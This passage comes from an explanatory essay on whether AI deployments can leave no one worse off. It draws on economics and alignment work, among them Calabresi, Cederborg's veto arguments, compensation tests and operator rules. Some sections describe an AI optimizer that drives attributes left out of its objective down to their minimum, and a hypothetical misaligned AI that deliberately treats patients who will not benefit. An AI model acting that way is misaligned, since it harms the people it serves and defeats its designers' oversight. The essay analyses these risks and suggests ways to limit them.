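A gap between two groups also does not show whether either group lost anything. If employment among the peers had grown from 100 to 110, a 19 percent gap would put the exposed group at 89, a fall. If it had grown to 125, the exposed group would be at 101, a slight rise. Other economists question whether AI caused the gap. Higher interest rates and the end of the technology industry's pandemic hiring boom also reduced openings for young programmers.

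A deployment fails the strict test if even one programmer is without a job she would otherwise have had. The result depends on the baseline, because a graduate whom nobody hires is no worse off than she was just before the AI arrived, but is worse off than she would have been without it.

### What an objective leaves out

An AI system can also make some people worse off if pursuing the objective its developers gave it uses up resources that matter for something the objective leaves out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) proves under what conditions this leads to bad outcomes.

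In this model, a person cares about several features of the world, called attributes, and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. The person gives a robot an objective that includes only some of the attributes. The robot then keeps changing the world to score higher on that objective, as far as the resources allow.

The paper's first theorem is that if this process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible level. This happens because, as long as an omitted attribute is above its minimum, the robot can lower it and use the resources for something in its objective.

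The second theorem covers the person's overall utility. Choose any level of utility, however low. The robot is certain to bring her down to that level in the long run, whichever incomplete objective she chose, if two conditions hold:

- The possible states of the world that are at least as good as any given level form a compact set. Roughly, this means that if we push the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or worse than that level.
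- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The designers tell the system to pursue only the first two. The table shows one path the system could take, with invented starting values and a minimum of zero for each attribute.

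| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 16 |
| Middle | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 |

The total rises at first, then drops below its starting point, so a designer who stopped the system partway through would be pleased with the result.

This model has one person who cares about many things. If each column instead represented a different person's welfare, the third and fourth people would already be worse off in the middle, when the total is highest. The system would fail the no-one-worse-off test long before the second theorem applied. The first theorem alone is enough to show that it fails, because anyone the objective omits who starts above the minimum ends up at the minimum.

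The theorems assume that the robot keeps optimizing until it has used everything available. A note-taker that a clinic installs and leaves alone doesn't do this, and it may improve group 1's notes with computing power that would never have gone to group 3. The theorems are more relevant to systems that compete for a fixed resource, such as people's attention or a doctor's time.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. The first is for the robot to keep every omitted attribute at its initial level, so that any gain on its objective is a real gain. This would build in a no-one-worse-off rule, but it is hard to protect many attributes that nobody has listed. The second is for the person to revise the objective at regular intervals. If the attributes stand for people, however, someone may have to lose before anyone notices that the objective left them out.

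### Whether a harmless change would already have happened

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi (1991), in *The Pointlessness of Pareto*, argues that we don't need to study particular technologies to know that every available change has a loser:

1. Suppose a change would make somebody better off and nobody worse off.
2. Somebody would then want the change, and nobody would have a reason to object.
3. People would therefore have made it already.
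4. If they have not, somebody must expect to lose from it.

We therefore know in advance that no harmless improvements remain to be made. Whatever arrangement we have now is Pareto-optimal, though Calabresi stresses that it may not be desirable.

An obvious objection is that people often miss good opportunities because they don't know about them, can't organize, or quarrel over how to divide the gains. Economists call these obstacles transaction costs. Calabresi argues that they are as real as the friction in an engine, so the fact that we could all be better off if bargaining were free doesn't mean that such a gain is available. If somebody knew a harmless way to remove the obstacles, he argues, we would already have used it.

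This answer protects the argument but makes its conclusion nearly true by definition. If every reason for not making a change counts as a cost, "harmless and available" means little more than "already made". Suppose the clinic never heard of option B because the vendor's email went to spam. On Calabresi's view, the clinic had no better option at the time. Its patients would probably disagree, with good reason, since a phone call could have fixed the problem.

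The argument also concerns only what people expect. Calabresi says that objectors may believe "rightly or wrongly" that they will lose, and he accepts that a change forced on everybody could turn out to benefit them all. So even if no change passes the test ex ante, some could still pass ex post.

Calabresi's premise that people would already have made a harmless change is least plausible when a technology is new. On the day a vendor releases a better note-taker, no clinic has had time to adopt it, so its absence from clinics is no evidence that it harms anyone. Calabresi says that the present arrangement remains optimal only until a better one becomes known and achievable without hurting anyone, and that people will then adopt it without needing advice. But somebody still has to find out whether the new arrangement hurts anyone. Because AI developers release new models so often, there will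 usually be recent options that nobody has checked.

Calabresi doubts that many changes would pass the strict test. He observes that most technological changes produce winners, but also losers who receive no compensation. The steam engine led to many kinds of accidents, and even manna from heaven would hurt farmers who sell food. Evidence could overturn this claim about what technology tends to do, but it is more convincing than his claim that the set of changes that pass must be empty.

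### Objecting to other people's gains

Calabresi sees especially few changes that harm no one because he counts almost anything as a loss. He considers a person worse off if she thinks the people who gain don't deserve it, even if nothing changes in her own life. His examples include people who object when the rich get richer, hate any move toward equality, or are simply envious. He accepts that the argument that every harmless change has already happened would fail if only money counted.

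These are external preferences, meaning preferences about how other people fare or who holds power. If they count, people can veto a system that never affects their own lives. A patient at another clinic could block option B because she thinks group 3 should not get better notes.

A commenter on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI safety, gave an example in which nine heretics and one fanatic have a button that can make 20 cakes. Each heretic cares about getting cake for himself and not being tortured. The fanatic's score is the number of cakes he gets minus the number the heretics get. If everyone gets two cakes, his score is 2 − 18 = −16, so he vetoes the plan. If he gets 11 and each heretic gets one, his score is 11 − 9 = 2, so everyone gains.

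A deal exists, but the fanatic's hostility gets him more than half the cakes. He will accept only if he receives at least as many as all nine heretics together.

Hostility on all sides makes a deal harder. Suppose n people each subtract k points from their own score for every point that somebody else gains. If we add up all the scores, each point of gain counts once in favor and k times against for each of the other n − 1 people:

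total score = (1 − k(n − 1)) × total gains

If k is larger than 1/(n − 1), the total score is negative whenever total gains are positive, so at least one person must be worse off, however large the gains are. Among 10,000 people, this happens if each person counts a stranger's gain as a loss just over one 9,999th as large. That is very little spite, although most people don't feel even that much toward everyone they have never met.

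### Bob and Dave

Thomas Cederborg, who writes about what a very powerful AI should aim for, describes someone whom, unlike the fanatic with the cakes, no compensation would satisfy.

Cederborg was discussing a version of AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea of coherent extrapolated volition, in which a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) works out what each person would want if they knew more and had reflected further. Delegates representing those wishes then negotiate over what the AI should do. If they fail to agree, a delegate chosen at random decides. Cederborg argues that this gives too much power to people who want heretics to suffer, because the other delegates will make large concessions to avoid what such a delegate might choose.

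David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher who posts as davidad, replied that the random delegate should have to choose a Pareto improvement on a world with "no superintelligence". Torture would make the heretics worse off than in that world, so the delegate could not choose it.

Cederborg agreed that this rules out torture, but he thinks it rules out everything else too. His example is a man called Bob, who has nothing to do with the Bob who bet on a cake. This Bob holds three views:

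- A powerful AI has a duty to punish heretics.
- An AI that fails in this duty is unethical.
- It is worse for an unethical AI to determine the fate of the world than for there to be no such AI, whatever benefits it brings.

Bob wants heretics punished, and Dave is a heretic who does not want to be punished. The AI makes Dave worse off if it punishes him and Bob worse off if it doesn't. Cederborg concludes that no action by the AI is a Pareto improvement, and that two such people out of billions are enough to cause this.

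Bob's complaint is about who is in charge, so he can consider himself worse off under an AI that spares heretics even though heretics already go unpunished. Cederborg argues that the attitudes behind this view are common. Many people would think badly of someone who saw a serious crime and could safely have called the police but did not. Many also care who holds power, and not just because of how it affects them.

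Another commenter at first put only a 20 percent chance on such objections ruling out every improvement, suggesting that the AI might create many human-level AIs that improved the world without determining its fate. Cederborg replied that creating them would determine the fate of the world. The commenter eventually agreed that the argument works against davidad's baseline, and suggested comparing the AI's actions with what would happen if it existed but did nothing. Under that baseline, any wrong in building the AI has already happened, so Bob can no longer use it to object to what the AI does next.

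Cederborg then introduced Bob2, who agrees with Bob except that he does not think an AI that never acts is in charge of anything. Bob2 objects only once the AI takes its first action.

| What happens | Dave | Bob | Bob2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| There is no AI | Unpunished | Accepts | Accepts |
| The AI exists but does nothing | Unpunished | Objects | Accepts |
| The AI acts and spares Dave | Unpunished | Objects | Objects |
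| The AI acts and punishes Dave | Punished | Accepts | Accepts |

Under the new baseline, Bob loses his veto because he is no worse off in the third row than in the second. Bob2 is worse off and keeps a veto, and Dave vetoes the fourth row under either baseline. The commenter found Bob2 less convincing than Bob, which seems fair. But the new baseline, like the clinic's switched-off baseline, cannot help anyone decide whether to build the AI.

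A deployment might fail the strict test even when the baseline is terrible. Cederborg imagines a baseline in which an AI makes everyone feel as if they were on fire. Two men, Gregg and Jeff, each object to any relief for heretics, and they define heresy so differently that every possible person is a heretic to at least one of them. Relieving anyone would therefore make Gregg or Jeff worse off by his own standards.

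A reader of Cederborg's post *a problem shared by many different alignment targets* doubted that anyone would give the first human-level AIs goals of this kind, and thought developers were more likely to build AIs that follow instructions. That may well be right, but Bob could then object to the people who give the instructions.

### Ways around the veto

The simplest response to Bob is to disregard preferences that other people should suffer. The commenter proposed removing them either from what the delegates want or from the check for Pareto improvements. Other people could still object to Dave cracking his knuckles, but not to Dave being happy. Economists already do something similar implicitly when they assess a tax reform without counting the disappointment of people who want others to suffer.

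Cederborg replied that this filter would miss Bob, who objects to an unethical AI and not to Dave's happiness. A broader filter that removed every preference about who holds power would also ignore people who object to living under a dictator, however well the dictator treats them.

Calabresi's argument applies here too. If we decide that somebody's loss is too unworthy to count, we rely on a value that not everyone shares. Anyone who excludes Bob's preference therefore has to defend the exclusion on moral grounds and can no longer present the test as neutral, though this is not a good reason to give Bob a veto over the future of humanity. Cederborg suggests giving each person meaningful influence over whether the AI adopts preferences that refer to them, so that Dave has a say in whether it adopts Bob's wish to punish him.

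Another hope is that people like Bob would change their minds if they knew more and thought longer. Many probably would, but the test requires all of them to. If 10,000 such people each had an independent 99.9 percent chance of giving up the view, the chance that they all would is again about 0.005 percent. In practice they would be responding to many of the same facts and arguments, so the real chance could be much higher. Cederborg thinks it would be a very bad idea to design the reflection process to guarantee that Bob changes, because the added complexity could have unforeseen side effects.

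The researcher Eric Drexler is more optimistic. His "Paretotopian" argument is that advanced AI could increase resources so much that almost every group would do far better by sharing the gains than by fighting over them. Suppose two groups have one unit each, and each group's welfare rises by one point whenever its resources grow tenfold. Once AI increases the total, they can share it equally or fight for it. If they fight, the loser keeps one unit and the winner takes the rest.

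| New total | Gain from sharing | Gain from winning a fight | Chance of winning needed to prefer a fight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 units | 0.18 | 0.30 | 58% |
| 2,000 units | 3.00 | 3.30 | 91% |

When the total is large, winning adds little to what a group would get by sharing, so it should fight only if it is very confident of winning. Large gains would also make it much easier to compensate people such as the dismissed note-takers.

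This is a good reason to expect that many deals will be possible when people mainly want resources for themselves. It does not help with Bob, who would turn down any number of cakes. The commenter also appealed to abundance, arguing that an AI that could reach an enormous number of stars would have a vast range of actions to choose from. Cederborg answered that the number of other options is irrelevant if one person demands something and another refuses it.

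It is hard to say how many people are like Bob. The commenter quoted a survey in which over 16 percent of people agreed that they would like to make some others suffer, even if it meant going to hell with them. Agreeing with a survey statement has no consequences, and most of these people would presumably accept a good enough offer, but a strict test fails if even one of them would refuse every offer.

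### Relying on an AI that may be misaligned

Even if all the stakeholders want the same thing, they may not know whether the AI will pursue it. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) studies a designer who must decide how much to rely on an AI without knowing whether it is aligned and tries to get the best result for the designer, or misaligned and tries to get the worst.

The AI chooses which patients receive a treatment. The designer scores +1 for each treated patient who benefits, −1 for each treated patient who does not, and 0 for each untreated patient. The designer cannot check the AI's reasoning but can fix how many patients it treats and limit how much its information reveals about who will benefit.

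In one of their examples, the treatment would work for four patients in nine, or 400 out of 900. Without the AI, the designer would treat nobody, since treating all 900 would score 400 − 500 = −100. The table compares three ways of using the AI. Its last column weights the worst case by five-eighths and the best case by three-eighths.

| Design | Patients treated | Best case | Worst case | Weighted score |
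| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ignore the AI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Full information | 400 | +400 | −400 | −100 |
| Limited information | 150 | +150 | −50 | +25 |

With full information, an AI can pick the 400 patients who will benefit if it is aligned, or 400 who won't if it is misaligned. Fudenberg and Liang prove that when information is unrestricted, each one-point gain in the best case along the frontier of efficient designs lowers the worst-case outcome by one point. Treating fewer patients reduces both the potential gain and the potential loss but does not improve the tradeoff between them.

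Limiting the information does improve the worst score. In the third row, the designer gives the AI only information that cannot single out any set of patients with a success rate below one-third. A misaligned AI that treats 150 patients must then help at least 50 of them, so the worst score is 50 − 100 = −50. An aligned AI can still identify patients who are sure to benefit, so it can still score 150.

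The only way to remove the worst-case loss entirely is to ignore the AI. Any way of relying on the AI that can beat the best decision made without it can also do worse than that decision. A designer who insisted on being no worse off even in the worst case would therefore have to give up all the gains.

The model's worst case is an extreme one, in which an AI with exact knowledge of how its information relates to the treatment's success does as much damage as the limits allow. Some of an ordinary faulty system's mistakes would instead benefit patients. The scores are also totals for the designer, so a positive score can include patients whom the treatment harmed. A test applied to each patient individually would be even harder to pass.

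A designer willing to accept some risk can use Fudenberg and Liang's advice, which is to rely on the AI first for groups in which the treatment's success rate is close to 50 percent. In their example, three age groups have success rates of 44, 70 and 10 percent. As the designer becomes more cautious, they should withdraw the AI from the 10 percent group first, then from the 70 percent group, and last from the 44 percent group.

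### What a veto costs

Suppose the system with 10,000 users makes ten of them five points worse off and the other 9,990 five points better off. A veto spares the ten a loss but denies everyone else a gain of the same size. Weighing losses against gains would justify the veto only if a loss counted at least 999 times as much as an equal gain.

The test avoids such weighing by letting anyone the system would make worse off block it, without letting those who would benefit require it. This asymmetry comes from using life without the AI as the baseline, so the test favors whichever arrangement came first. If the system were already running, switching it off would also fail the test, because it would make 9,990 people worse off.

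Waymo's driverless cars could fail the strict test because of a single injured pedestrian who would otherwise have been safe. But by the company's figures, there would have been about 75 more crashes that injured pedestrians if the cars had been kept off the road.

There are reasons to give losses some extra weight. Many people believe that harming someone is worse than failing to help, and a clinic that harms a patient owes her an explanation that it may not owe to someone it never treated. A veto is also easier to defend if the harm is permanent and the developer can fix the system in a few months. These reasons might justify counting a loss several times over, but it is hard to see how they could justify giving it unlimited weight.

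Kanbur accepts that his concern for poor people who lose from a reform could lead to "policy paralysis", but replies that a value judgment should not be "held hostage to practicality". It is reasonable to regret these losses even when no policy could have avoided them, but his reply is less convincing as a rule for making decisions, because paralysis also harms people, many of whom may be poor.

Calabresi notes that choosing to do nothing also affects who gets what. He also warns that requiring innovators to compensate every loser could block changes that would help deserving people a great deal and harm others only a little. Even looking for a harmless alternative takes effort that could have gone into an improvement somebody else needed more.

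A veto also tends to favor people who are already doing well. A patient who sees a good doctor every month has something to lose from an imperfect AI, while someone who cannot get an appointment has much less to lose and may gain a great deal. If the first patient can block the system, the second keeps waiting for an appointment.

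## Weaker tests that keep some of the protection

In 1939 the economist Nicholas Kaldor proposed a test that gives nobody a veto. In one of his examples, repealing Britain's tariffs on imported grain raised the country's total income but made landlords poorer. Kaldor argued that economists could recommend such a policy without proving that nobody would suffer. They only had to show that everyone else would still be better off after fully compensating the landlords. He considered whether to actually pay the landlords a political question.

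John Hicks extended the idea, and economists now usually call it the Kaldor-Hicks test. A change passes if the winners could compensate the losers, whether or not they do. In the clinic's table, groups 1 and 2 gain a combined 70 points under option C and group 3 loses two points, so C passes. A, B and D also pass, because nobody loses under them.

If points can move freely between groups, any switch that raises the total passes the test. The test can therefore rank B above A, which the Pareto criterion cannot do. Replacing B with C also passes, though it would take another 12 points from group 3 and give the other two groups 35 more.

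### Compensation that nobody pays

Group 3 may reasonably object that a hypothetical payment doesn't help it. Glick and Lozada (2025), in *The Flawed Welfare Foundations of Pro-Free Trade Arguments*, compare the test to taking a car from a dealer. Taking the car and paying for it is a good arrangement, but that doesn't make it good to take the car without paying. Similarly, C might be acceptable if group 3 got its two points back, but without them C leaves the group at 48.

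Lozada (2021) adds, in a draft paper, that a theft would pass the test if the thief were rich enough to have paid the owner's price and still come out ahead, while the same theft by someone too poor to pay would fail. This is because economists usually measure gains by what people are willing and able to pay, which gives the rich more influence over the result.

A traditional defense is that losses even out over many policies, with one group losing this time and another next time. The economist Paul Samuelson thought most economists had relied on some version of this defense, and he called David Ricardo's version "a comfortable wishful guess". It seems especially weak for the clinic, because Group 3 loses under C due to software handling mixed languages badly, and the next product may well have the same fault.

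Hicks eventually gave up the test. By 1975 he doubted that anyone had a reason to care about "potential welfare". He also questioned the ordinary Pareto criterion, because it counts an extra course on a rich man's table as an improvement.

### Approving a change and then its reversal

In 1941 Tibor Scitovsky found a different problem with the test. It can favor a change and then favor undoing it. Suppose two clinics, North and South, share a budget for nurses and scanners. Each clinic does best with one nurse and one scanner. Two nurses or two scanners are less useful than that pair, but more useful than a single nurse or a single scanner.

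| Plan | North gets | South gets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | 2 nurses | 1 scanner |
| Second | 1 nurse | 2 scanners |

If the clinics switch from the first plan to the second, South gains and North loses. South could then give North a scanner. North would have one nurse and one scanner, which is better than two nurses, and South would still have the one scanner it started with, so the switch passes the test.

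Switching back also passes the test, because North could give South a nurse. South would then have one nurse and one scanner instead of two scanners, and North would still have one nurse. Since nobody actually hands anything over, a manager who followed the test could switch back and forth forever.

Scitovsky proposed approving a change only if it passes the compensation test and its reversal fails. If both the change and its reversal pass, this stricter test cannot choose between the two plans.

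The reversal cannot happen in the clinic's table if points can be transferred one for one, because the option with the higher total always wins. It becomes possible when the options provide different things to share, such as interpreters' hours under one and software licenses under another.

Lozada proves that a change that makes everyone worse off can pass a version of the test that looks only at how people could share out the goods. Suppose two clinics, North and South, each begin with one nurse and one scanner. A third scanner arrives, but a manager gives both nurses to North and all three scanners to South. If both clinics would rather have one of each, both are worse off. The change still passes, because the manager could have left each clinic its original nurse and scanner and given South the extra scanner. Versions based on what people would pay avoid this particular result, since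 a change can pass them only if somebody gains.

### Paying the losers

The clinic can avoid these problems by compensating group 3. If it moves two points from group 1 to group 3, option C becomes (93, 75, 50), which is a Pareto improvement on no AI. If it moves 12 points instead, C becomes (83, 75, 60), which is as good as B for group 3 and better for the other two groups. A clinic that could transfer welfare without loss should therefore prefer C with compensation to B.

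In practice it can only transfer things like money, interpreters and longer appointments, and some of the value will be lost along the way. C produces such large gains that group 3 could get back to 50 even if 97 percent of what the others gave up were lost. Matching B is harder because groups 1 and 2 have 35 more points under C than under B, and group 3 needs 12 of them, so about a third of what they give up must reach group 3.

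The clinic also has to know who was made worse off and by how much, and no payment fully makes up for a missed diagnosis. Calabresi warned that compensating every loser could block valuable changes, and that concern applies here too.

Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, examine when compensation could work for a whole economy. They argue that people who don't yet know whether they will be workers or innovators would want insurance against AI lowering their wages, and that in a perfect insurance market the winners would owe the losers a payout. That market does not exist, partly because people would have had to buy the insurance before anyone had a clear idea of AI. Korinek and Stiglitz therefore see redistribution as a substitute for the missing insurance rather than as interference with an efficient market.

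Whether everyone can gain then depends on the conditions:

- If markets work well and redistribution costs nothing, the winners can always compensate the losers.
- If redistribution is expensive enough, compensation may use up more than the technology adds. Workers would then be rational to oppose it.
- If markets work badly, a new technology can make it impossible to keep everyone as well off as before, even when redistribution is free.

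Their example of badly working markets is farming before the Great Depression. Better farming methods lowered food prices and farmers' incomes. Many farmers could not borrow enough to move to the cities, and they bought fewer manufactured goods, so city workers suffered too.

Korinek and Stiglitz are fairly optimistic about AI, because governments can change patents and competition law as well as taxes. Their model also identifies a source of money. Let H be human labor, M machine labor that can replace it, and K capital such as buildings and ordinary equipment. When the economy adds a small amount of machine labor:

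(H + M) · F_LL + K · F_KL = 0

For each added unit of labor, F_LL is the change in the wage and F_KL is the change in the return on each unit of capital. The formula means that owners of existing capital gain exactly what existing labor loses, in addition to what the new machines produce.

For example, suppose output is the square root of labor times capital, so 100 workers and 100 units of capital produce 100 units of output, split equally between workers and owners. Adding machines that do the work of 21 people raises output to 110. The workers' income falls from 50 to 45.5, the machines earn 9.5, and the owners of the old capital get 55 instead of 50 without having done anything new. A tax of 4.5 on the owners' gain would bring the workers back to 50 and leave the owners slightly ahead.

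A tax on old capital would not discourage investment already made, but the government would have to distinguish old capital from new. In the long run, the gains may go to owners of something in fixed supply, such as land. A tax on land doesn't reduce the amount of land, so it could also fund compensation. Even a tax on new capital can work if investors don't cut back too much in response.

These results are about protecting broad groups. Korinek and Stiglitz acknowledge that clear Pareto improvements become very hard to find when every individual counts, since a competitor's better idea may bankrupt an entrepreneur. They suggest a safety net for people in that position.

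### How much compensation would cost

Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, calculate the taxes needed as AI becomes more productive. In their model, AI lowers the wages of workers it can replace and raises the wages of workers who build it. The table applies their formulas to a simple case in which the two groups are the same size, both start with a wage of 50, and only the builders produce AI.

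| AI productivity | Replaceable workers' wage | Builders' wage | Tax on builders to keep the others at 50 | Tax on builders to equalize incomes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 25 | 100 | 25% | 37.5% |
| 16 | 12.5 | 200 | 19% | 47% |
| 100 | 5 | 500 | 9% | 49.5% |

The tax needed to prevent losses is highest in the middle of the transition. After that it can fall, because the builders' wages grow much faster than the losses they have to cover. Sharing the gains equally requires a tax that keeps rising.

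If a monopoly produces the AI, a tax on its profits cannot cover the losses at first, because the profits grow more slowly than the workers' shortfall. The government would also have to tax the builders until the profits caught up.

The model assumes that people work just as much whatever the tax rate, which is more plausible at 9 percent than at 49.5 percent. The tax also depends on people earning high wages by building AI, so it would raise little if AI took over that work.

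In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) consider an AI that can do every essential task. They expect most income to eventually go to the owners of physical capital, including computers and robots. They therefore favor either taxing that capital to pay everyone a basic income or giving everyone a share in it. People could not sell these shares, because ownership might otherwise become concentrated again.

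A tax on the use of AI models might reduce inequality at first, but Growiec and colleagues expect it to become irrelevant as AI software earns a smaller share of total income. Capital taxes have a more immediate problem, because owners can move capital abroad. International cooperation would help, and one proposal would base each company's contribution on its domestic sales.

Equal payments alone would not satisfy the no-one-worse-off test, because they don't depend on how much each person lost. Suppose every adult receives $15,000 a year. A translator who has lost $40,000 is still $25,000 short, while a neighbor who lost nothing is $15,000 better off. The policy may still greatly reduce inequality, which is what Growiec and colleagues want.

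### Allowing small losses

Instead of compensating group 3, the clinic could accept losses up to a set limit. Option C passes with a limit of two points per group but fails with a limit of one. Options A, B and D pass under any limit.

A bounded-loss rule is easier to check than the strict test. A large enough trial can show that group 3's average has probably fallen by no more than two points, but no trial can prove that it hasn't fallen at all. Satija and colleagues' algorithm also allowed a small tolerance.

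The limit has to cover the total loss since a fixed date. Otherwise small losses from repeated updates could add up, as they can when a baseline drifts.

The rule must also require the system to do some good, because an option that scored (48, 48, 48) would satisfy a two-point limit while making everybody worse off. Two points may also matter much more to a patient with a score of 20 than to one with a score of 95.

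### Floors

A floor protects people near the bottom by setting a level below which the AI may not push them. C passes with a floor of 45 and fails with a floor of 49. Unlike a loss limit, a floor allows any loss that ends above it. If group 1 scored 95, a new system could reduce its score to 46 without breaching a floor of 45.

A floor above the current level creates a different problem. With a floor of 55, only B passes. Using no AI also fails, so if B were unavailable, the rule would reject every choice the clinic had. A more sensible rule would forbid pushing anyone below 55, or further down if they are already below it, but would allow improvements that still leave someone short of 55.

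Floors make the most sense for specific interests, such as emergency care or privacy, where people can agree on a minimum without agreeing on how to measure a person's overall well-being. AI developers already set some of these floors. They let other companies, known as operators, build products on their models, but limit what operators can do to users.

The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude lets operators restrict Claude's help but not turn Claude against users. Whatever the operator's instructions, Claude should tell users what it can't help with, even if it doesn't explain why, so they can look for help elsewhere. It should also direct them to emergency services or basic safety information when someone's life is at risk. Operators cannot have Claude manipulate users against their interests or help with illegal actions against them, such as unlawful data collection.

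The duty to tell users what Claude cannot help with is particularly relevant to a no-one-worse-off standard. Suppose the clinic uses Claude only to book appointments, and a patient asks about a drug reaction. If Claude keeps offering her appointment times, she may lose hours before she calls a pharmacist, whereas she would lose only a minute if it told her at once that it cannot help.

The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, makes a narrower promise. People who use OpenAI's own consumer products, such as ChatGPT, should have easy access to safety-critical information and be able to learn the important rules behind the model's behavior. OpenAI encourages but does not require companies that build on its models to follow these principles. A patient using the clinic's own assistant might therefore have less protection than one using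 ChatGPT.

None of these rules guarantees good service. An AI note-taker could satisfy all of them and still garble group 3's second language. Because the rules are meant to protect users, they do little for the human note-takers the clinic dismisses.

### Choosing by the worst-off group

The clinic could also choose whichever option gives the worst-off group the highest score. The lowest score is 60 under B, 50 under A and D, and 48 under C, so the clinic would choose B. This rule resembles the principle the philosopher John Rawls proposed for judging a society's basic institutions.

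This rule does not protect people against losses. If the groups began at (90, 50, 50), it would allow a change to (60, 60, 60), even though group 1 would lose 30 points. Supporters may accept this loss because group 1 started much better off.

An option that scores (60.1, 60.1, 60.1) is a harder case. The rule ranks it above B, even though groups 1 and 2 would together lose almost 15 points so that group 3 could gain 0.1 points. Giving the worst-off group extra weight instead of absolute priority would avoid this, but the clinic would then have to choose the weight.

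### Requiring a share of the gains

A sharing rule keeps the no-one-worse-off baseline and also requires every group to receive a minimum share of the total gain. Suppose the minimum is 20 percent. Option A creates 40 points and group 3 gets none, so A fails. Option B creates 45 points and group 3 gets 10, or 22 percent, so B passes. Options C and D also fail.

A minimum of 5 percent would have given each of the nine people in the earlier surplus example 495 units instead of 0.01. Such a rule could also make people more likely to accept the deal. Korinek and Stiglitz cite experiments in which one person proposes how to divide some money and another can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. People often reject offers they consider unfair, and workers who could block an innovation might do the same if they were offered only enough to break even.

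However, the rule can reject an improvement. Suppose the vendor raises group 1's score under B from 70 to 90 without affecting anyone else. The total gain rises to 65 and group 3's share falls to 15 percent, so the better version fails. The vendor could pass by removing the improvement, which is levelling down. An exception could allow changes that make nobody worse off than under an option already accepted. This would fix the case above, but a vendor could then start with a fair option and give every later gain to one group.

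### Whose complaint is strongest

Contractualists, following the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, ask whether anyone could reasonably reject a principle. One simple way to apply this is to choose the option for which the largest complaint from any group is smallest. A group's complaint against an option is the number of points by which its score under that option falls short of its best available score.

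| Option | Group 1's complaint | Group 2's complaint | Group 3's complaint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 45 | 25 | 10 |
| A | 15 | 15 | 10 |
| B | 25 | 10 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| D | 44 | 25 | 10 |

C wins if complaints are judged by size alone, because its strongest complaint is only 12 points. But group 3 can argue that its complaint deserves extra weight, since it is the worst-off group and the only one that C harms. If group 3's complaints count double, A wins because its strongest complaint is 20, compared with 24 for C and 25 for B. If they count triple, B wins with 25, compared with 30 for A and 36 for C.

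So the result depends on how much extra weight group 3's position deserves. Contractualists can at least argue about that weight directly, by asking what group 3 could say to group 1 and what group 1 could reply.

The result can also depend on an option that nobody chooses. If the vendor withdraws C, the best available scores fall to 80, 65 and 60. A was ahead of B while C was available, but the two now tie because the strongest complaint against each is ten points.

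Comparing complaints one at a time also ignores how many people share them. In the example where ten people lose five points and 9,990 gain five, one person's possible loss equals another's possible gain. Many contractualists would break such a tie by counting the people on each side. But if the ten lost six points each, a strict comparison would favor them over the other 9,990.

### A combined test

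Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, combine several of these ideas. Their preprint, from August 2026, measures an AI system by its "return on flourishing", which is the improvement in people's lives divided by the resources used. It considers physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary well-being. A company should normally expand a system only if it meets five conditions:

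1. The total return is positive compared with what would have happened otherwise.
2. No important dimension of well-being falls below an agreed threshold.
3. No substantially affected group suffers an unacceptable loss.
4. The result holds up under other reasonable weights, measures and time periods.
5. The system does at least as well as feasible alternatives.

They illustrate the test with an imaginary company that introduces AI into about 2,000 jobs over 12 months. Output rises by 15 percent and errors fall by 12 percent, but workers have less autonomy, financial security and meaning in their work. This would probably pass an ordinary business case review. Under the combined test, the company would have to change the design, perhaps by guaranteeing retraining or sharing the gains through higher pay. It would then measure the new version against the original baseline, which also helps prevent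 drift.

The clinic's decision depends mainly on the third condition. If a two-point loss is acceptable, C is the natural choice because it has the highest total. If it isn't, B has the highest total among the remaining options. The fourth condition also counts against C, because B overtakes C if group 3's points get enough extra weight.

Ruan and colleagues want the people affected to help set the thresholds, along with law and ethics, so that the deploying company doesn't decide alone. They provide no numbers, and nobody has yet tested the method in a field trial. The test's strictness depends heavily on the thresholds. If they allow no losses, the test is at least as strict for groups as the no-one-worse-off test, but if they are generous, it comes close to maximizing the total.

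The fifth condition also needs a clear measure. Suppose D costs $100 and produces one point, while B costs $10,000 and produces less than half a point per $100. A clinic that compared only points per dollar would choose D, even though D does almost nothing.

The table compares the rules, using no AI as the baseline and assuming that the combined test ranks alternatives by their totals.

| Rule | A | B | C | D |
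| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No one worse off | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts |
| Kaldor-Hicks | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Actual compensation | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts if group 3 gets at least 2 points | Accepts |
| Loss limit | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts if the limit is at least 2 | Accepts |
| Floor of 50 or lower | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts if the floor is at most 48 | Accepts |
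| Best for the worst-off group | Rejects | Chooses | Rejects | Rejects |
| At least 20% of the gains each | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| Weakest strongest complaint | Chooses if group 3 counts double | Chooses if group 3 counts triple | Chooses if all count equally | Rejects |
| Combined test | Rejects | Chooses if a 2-point loss is unacceptable | Chooses if a 2-point loss is acceptable | Rejects |
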